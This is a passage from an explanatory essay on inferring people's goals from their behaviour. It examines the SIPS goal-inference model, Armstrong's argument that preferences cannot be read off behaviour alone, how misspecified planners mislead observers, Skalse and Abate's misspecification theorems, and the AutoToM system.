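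The sample is small, and the researchers designed the trajectories to show notable mistakes, which SIPS handles well. According to Zhi-Xuan's *2024 faculty research statement*, a further study in 2021 also found that SIPS matches people's inferences from failed plans in ways that standard algorithms cannot.

Such studies test whether SIPS interprets behaviour as people do, not whether people interpret it correctly. Suppose the agent with the wasted key had taken the same path but had wanted only to open the door. The eight observers and SIPS would have given the same answers as they did, and the correlation would still have been 0.89. Adding a thousand observers would make that figure more precise but would provide no more evidence about what the agent wanted.

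How much this matters depends on whether there are facts about what people prefer. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a preference is an interpretation of an agent and not a fact about the world. People agree about each other's preferences because evolution gave them similar machinery for empathy. An AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly might conclude that people are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view "It would not be wrong". We would have to give an AI our machinery for it to interpret us as we interpret ourselves. On this view, a model can be correct only in the sense of matching human judgement, so a high correlation with that judgement is progress, although the judgement of the person concerned should presumably count for more than that of eight onlookers.

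A forum user called Veedrac rejects this view with an analogy to temperature. The choice between a scale that rises with heat and one that falls is arbitrary, but some things are still hotter than others. In the same way, Veedrac argues, people really do like some things more than others, whatever sign a modeller gives to the reward. If so, γ has a correct sign, and someone who understood how mental states work might find it. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only what follows from behaviour. But nothing in the bounded-planner model measures liking, so even if Veedrac is right, the modeller still has to assume the sign.

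Relying on human judgement can also build programmers' assumptions into a system without their noticing. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* gives the example of programmers who train a network on examples to filter out clickbait, correct its mistakes and train it again. Clickbait is roughly what people click on but would not really want to see, so each correction depends on the programmers' own ideas about what other people want, though they may think they are only fixing bugs. Armstrong expects such assumptions to fail in unfamiliar situations, or where users and programmers differ. In a smaller example from the maze experiments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the reliability parameter of the inverse reinforcement learning baseline to 5 for the illustrated mazes because this brought its results closer to the range of human judgements. The choice was fair to the baseline,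 but it also built human opinion into a method that is supposed to infer goals from behaviour.

### Can the cost of thinking justify the planner?

Another possible source of support is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited powers of thought. A resource-rational agent weighs the reward it expects against the time and effort needed to work out how to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this could explain many biases as efficient shortcuts in the environments where humans evolved, and so provide a prior over planners. But they say that the approach seems extremely difficult to carry out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

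Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that their model reflects resource rationality, because its agents are less likely to undertake searches that need a lot of computation. The doubt about evolution does not affect their model, since they choose a distribution of budgets rather than deriving one from ancestral environments. Resource rationality therefore supports only the general idea that agents limit their planning, not the specific assumptions that r is 2, that q is 0.95 or that the agent ignores doors when it estimates distance.

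The doubt about difficulty does apply to anyone who tries to derive those numbers. Suppose examining a state lowers an agent's utility by 0.01, so an average search of 38 states lowers it by 0.38. If the gem is worth 1, the search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 38 percentage points. If the gem is worth 10, 4 points is enough. The right budget therefore depends on how much the agent wants the gem, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out. The 2020 model avoids this circularity by drawing budgets from the same distribution whatever the goal.

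Resource rationality also cannot determine the sign of γ, because it assumes that agents seek reward. Evolution alone cannot determine it either, because natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that eats because it wants food leaves as many offspring as one that hates food and always pursues what it hates. An observer might still prefer planners that would do well under most reward functions. That would favour a positive γ, but it would be another assumption that the observer cannot check against behaviour.

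Resource rationality also explains little about most biases. Armstrong's *What are biases anyway* lists nine kinds. Bounded rationality changes how an agent predicts consequences, and Boltzmann noise changes how it selects actions. But weakness of will gives some short-term wants more weight than long-term ones, and prejudice has the same form as a preference. A planner that errs only by searching too little cannot represent such biases, so an observer who assumes this planner would have to treat them as part of what the person wants.

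### Looking inside the agent

An observer who could see how an agent reaches its decisions would have more evidence than its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, the poker player who calls Bob's bet, and imagine two programs she might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Alice calls under both programs, but anyone who read them could tell whether she wants money or wants Bob to win.

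This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a brain have no names. Armstrong has since distinguished three levels of knowledge: what an agent does, the mechanism that produces that behaviour, and what the parts of the mechanism mean. Simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism from behaviour, but a poor one for working out what the mechanism's parts mean.

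Someone who could observe the agent's search directly might confirm that it exists, count the states it examines and work out the heuristic. They might also find a quantity that rises as the agent gets closer to the blue gem. They would still have to decide whether that quantity represents how good or how bad the agent's situation is, which is the same problem as finding the sign of γ. Extra assumptions could settle this. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests giving AI systems the priors that people may use to link behaviour to preferences, such as the assumption that regret is bad. If the agent showed regret when it reached the second door without a key, this would be evidence that it wants the blue gem, provided the observer could recognise regret.

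### Shared assumptions about goals

Zhi-Xuan's own remarks are closer to Armstrong's position than to a rebuttal of it. Posting on a discussion forum as xuan, Zhi-Xuan doubts that deep reinforcement learning systems will learn a concept such as promising in a way that carries over to new situations, unless designers build in a bias towards the right kind of structure. Zhi-Xuan calls this a worry related to Armstrong's theorem.

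Elsewhere in the same discussions, xuan is optimistic about inferring goals from a very large range of possibilities, because people in similar cultures have similar priors over goals and seem to manage it. In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues look to language models for such a prior, since earlier models of goal inference have typically relied on short, fixed lists of goals written by the modeller. A language model learns from what people write, so it could supply many of the assumptions that people share. It could also give gems a higher prior probability than doors as goals. But xuan acknowledges that inference gets harder, for people as well as machines, when the observer cannot assume that the agent shares its priors about goals and tasks.

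## What happens when the assumed planner or list of goals is wrong?

An observer who relies on an assumed planner needs it to be at least roughly right. In the main accuracy tests it was right, because SIPS assumed the same planner that had generated the non-optimal trajectories. One of the four NeurIPS referees of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper called this evaluation circular, comparing it to generating data from a statistical model, fitting the same model to the data, and concluding that it is the right model for data in general. Another referee saw no reason to believe that people search the way the assumed planner does. People might, for example, be able to keep only a few options in mind at once, and they might not use the heuristics that are popular in planning research. This referee asked for a study of whether SIPS could infer the goals of real people.

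Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded with new tests that changed the agents but kept SIPS's usual assumptions. They granted that their planner leaves out limits such as memory, but argued that people probably use equally rough models of each other. The area chair accepted their paper on the understanding that they would explicitly acknowledge misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed planner and the real one, as a limitation. They did not mention it in the published limitations section, although they conceded when discussing the new tests that the model cannot capture every aspect of human planning.

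### Tests with mismatched planners

The table shows how often SIPS ranked the true goal first three-quarters of the way through a trajectory.

| Who produced the behaviour | Maze | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded planner that SIPS assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Bounded planner with shorter searches (q = 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Bounded planner with noisier searches (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Bounded planner with another heuristic | 0.90 | 0.43 |
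| Boltzmann-rational agents | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimal planner | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| (Guessing) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The other heuristic in the maze was walking distance, which is better than counting rows and columns because it accounts for walls. In Block Words, it was a crude count of the parts of the goal not yet achieved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that SIPS is relatively robust. They attribute the drops partly to the agents, since an agent that plans badly behaves almost at random, and its goal would be hard for any observer to infer. By the same reasoning, a mismatch can even help if the agent plans better than the observer expects.

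To test this explanation, one can hold the agents fixed and change only what the observer assumes. The paper's supplement contains these comparisons.

| Agents | Observer assumes the right planner | Observer assumes a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, shorter searches (q = 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Maze, walking distance | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Block Words, crude count | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Block Words, usual heuristic | 0.77 | 0.33 |

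The explanation holds for the crude count in Block Words, where even an observer who assumes the right planner does badly. It fails for the shorter searches in the maze. An observer who knows about them scores 0.73, as high as in the matched case, so the whole drop to 0.53 comes from the wrong assumption. The loss is largest in the last row, where the agents are easy to read but an observer who wrongly expects them to use the crude count does little better than guessing. Some of that loss may come from approximation, because a crude heuristic produces such varied plans that few simulated agents will match the real one.

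The supplement also casts doubt on the claim that a mismatch can help. The main text gives a score of 0.90 for the mismatched case, but the supplement gives 0.80 for an observer who wrongly assumes rows and columns and 0.90 for one who correctly assumes walking distance. Small differences mean little anyway, because the scores for bounded planners are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 trajectories per test. A gap of 0.1 would then be three trajectories.

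The five people produced 30 trajectories each, half in the maze and half in Block Words. The results on these trajectories are the best evidence that SIPS can interpret agents that nobody programmed. However, these people may have planned almost perfectly. In the maze, SIPS scored about the same on them as on optimal planners. A referee asked whether they had made mistakes or turned back, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not report the answer. The data may not include any failures, because the experimenters recorded each sequence of actions once the person had reached the goal, and people could abandon a task if the goal was out of reach. The researchers also do not report how other methods performed on the same trajectories.

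The tests also leave out some important kinds of mismatch. Every simulated agent knew the rules and layout of its environment, and the people could see the current state on a screen and choose from a list of available actions. No agent had false beliefs, such as expecting a key where there was none, or a systematic bias, such as procrastination. Every agent had a goal on the observer's list.

### Becoming confident of the wrong goal

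Assuming the wrong planner can mislead an observer without any warning. Suppose a red gem lies to the left and a blue gem to the right, each behind a locked door, and the key to each door lies beside the other door. The agent wants the blue gem and plans well, so it goes left to fetch the key 90% of the time. The observer assumes a planner that ignores doors and heads straight for the gem it wants 90% of the time. This assumption fits the agent's behavior exactly, so the observer wrongly concludes that the agent wants the red gem.

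The observer watches the agent go left in three such mazes. Under the assumed planner, going left is nine times as likely for an agent that wants red as for one that wants blue. Starting from even odds, the observer reaches 9³ = 729 to 1 in favour of red, a probability of 99.9%. The wrong explanation fits the behaviour as well as the right one, because the behaviour has a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, under each. Watching more mazes of the same kind would only make the observer more confident that the agent wants red.

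Now suppose the observer assigns a 10% prior probability to the planner that fetches keys. After the same three mazes, the probability of red is 90% instead of 99.9%. The agent then goes right in two mazes without doors, where both planners head straight for the gem. The probability of blue rises to 50% after the first of these and 90% after the second. An observer who considered only the planner that ignores doors would still be 90% sure of red.

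### How much error can the inference tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this problem in general. The observer knows the agent's whole policy and looks for a reward function from which the assumed planner would produce it. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, no error in that assumption is safe. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. An error in β, the agent's reliability, does no harm.

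Systematic errors violate this condition. Nora keeps her old savings plan every year although switching would be better for her, so her most frequent action is not the best one. The agent that wasted its key had a planner likely to make that mistake.

Errors in β can also matter in practice, because real observers see only a small part of a policy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports simulations and a user study in which overestimating people's rationality made inferences about their goals much less accurate. Fitting β to human data improved the inferences, even when people's errors were systematic.

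A later paper by the same researchers, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how wrong the inferred reward function can be. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. The discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. Theorem 4 shows that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the inferred reward function may be at least 0.5 away from the true one. This holds for both optimal and Boltzmann-rational planners, in any environment where actions make a difference.

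The proof uses the fact that an observer can move reward between steps without changing the behaviour it expects. Suppose a traveller can go straight home or stop at a shop first. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 900 to the reward for entering the shop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for going home from there has no net effect, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. An observer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell the new reward function from the old one. But if the traveller's real factor is 0.91, the changes add up to 900 − 910 = −10. The observer may infer a reward function that, at the traveller's real discount factor, makes stopping at the shop look like a serious mistake, even if the traveller prefers to stop. With larger sums, an even smaller difference between the discount factors has the same effect.

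A companion theorem covers errors about what actions do. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, an agent on a slippery floor tries to step right and lands right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for landing right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, which also averages 1. An agent that believes the floor is slippery is equally keen to step right under both. If the floor is firm, the agent always lands right, which is worth −1 under the second reward function. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the floor is firm would conclude that it likes this outcome. An agent's false beliefs, which the tests of SIPS left out, can therefore lead an observer to infer the opposite of its preference.

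These theorems describe the worst case and don't show how often it occurs. Nobody would ordinarily suppose that a traveller gains 900 by entering a shop and loses 1,000 by leaving it. Skalse and Abate point out that the result about discounting no longer holds if the observer knows that only one step in the environment earns a reward. The goals in the 2020 model are close to this, since each gives a reward only when the agent reaches it. An observer who must choose among three gems cannot infer an elaborate set of rewards that cancel out, but this restriction protects the observer only if the true goal is on the list.

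### Learning the planner

If a wrong planner is dangerous, the observer could try to learn the right one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) considered this option in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. People are often shortsighted or averse to risk. A modeller could describe each bias mathematically, but each description adds its own assumptions. A machine-learning system could instead learn from data how people plan.

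The no-free-lunch result still applies to a system that learns how people plan, so the system needs information or assumptions beyond observed behaviour. It could watch people perform tasks whose rewards it already knows, learn how they plan, and assume they plan the same way on other tasks. Or it could start with a nearly optimal planner and depart from it only as far as needed to fit the data. Known rewards take a lot of work to collect, and they have to be correct. Starting near optimality works badly when people are far from optimal, which is when a learned planner would be most useful.

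Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) take a less ambitious approach in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. They fix the form of the planner and infer each agent's goal and how long it runs the planner. The 2020 model draws every search budget from the same distribution, so it cannot learn that one agent habitually plans further ahead than another. Jacob and colleagues tested their method on inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers mean from what they say, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed Boltzmann models in all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with players' skill and with the difficulty of the task, which suggests that they reflect how much people actually think. But because the form of the planner is fixed, the method would not discover that an agent uses a different kind of search.

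A person's biases can help an observer learn what the person wants, if the observer assumes the right planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so the observer learns nothing about them. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals where it is. An observer who assumed this person was rational would misread the same move.

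### Longer lists of goals

Rohin Shah, who also worked on the 2019 paper about learning biases, doubted in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020 that SIPS would still work with many possible goals, even with unlimited computing power. The experiments used at most 20. A model that allows for failed plans can explain the same path as a success at one goal or a failure at another. One explanation will probably stand out when there are few goals, but several may be plausible when there are many.

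Lengthening the list of possible goals can make the observer much less confident in the true one. Suppose the true goal gives the observed path a probability of 0.5, and every other goal gives it 0.01 because the planner could have made an unlikely mistake. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the true goal's posterior probability is 72% on a list of 20 but only 5% on a list of 1,000. It still ranks first, so a score that counts only how often the true goal ranks first would not show this drop. Further observation would help if it ruled out most of the mistaken plans. Otherwise, the observer needs a prior that treats some goals as much more likely than others.

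Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list two limitations of their model's goals: the set is finite, though people can have infinitely many goals, and every goal is treated as final, though people often pursue one goal as a means to another. In 2024 Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues replaced the short list of goals in a version of Block Words where the observer has to guess which word someone is spelling. Their model uses the letters stacked so far to propose words that contain them, then checks whether someone spelling each word would have made those moves. It is about as accurate as an exact calculation over hundreds of words and needs much less computation. Like people, it makes mistakes when the first few letters suggest the wrong word. The method depends on knowing that the goal is an English word, and observers usually know far less than that about what people want.

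### Models built by language models

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to do much of the work that earlier modellers did by hand. The system answers questions about what characters in a story or video believe or want. The language model lists what an observer could see and selects which hidden variables matter, such as a character's goals, beliefs and observations. It then proposes a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The system uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates into an answer.

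In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The system's first model includes the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and gives each answer a 50% probability. The system then adds her goal and action to the model, so that her use of the roses becomes evidence about her belief.

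AutoToM averaged 81% accuracy on five sets of such questions. GPT-4o, the language model it runs on, scored 63% by itself, and a version of AutoToM with models specified by hand scored 83%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures do not show whether current language models would still benefit from AutoToM.

Unlike the 2020 model, AutoToM doesn't require anyone to list the goals or decide in advance which variables matter, and it allows the agent to have false beliefs, as does the 2026 version of SIPS. But it still needs a planner. It uses a language model's estimate of how likely someone with a given belief and goal is to act in a given way, instead of a search algorithm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be inaccurate, and that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or omits a variable that matters.

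The rule for choosing between models is a further weakness. AutoToM scores each model by

U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables),

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the system is sure, and α is a small penalty for size. The first model of Kavya scored −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so the system went on to expand it. The formula rewards confidence but does not check how well the model predicts what the agent did.

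In the example with the two gems, such a rule would pick the wrong observer. After three mazes, the observer who considers only the planner that ignores doors has an entropy of 0.01, compared with 0.33 for the one who considers both planners. After the two mazes without doors, both are about 90% sure, one of red and the other of blue. The penalty for size would then favour the simpler model, which infers the wrong gem.
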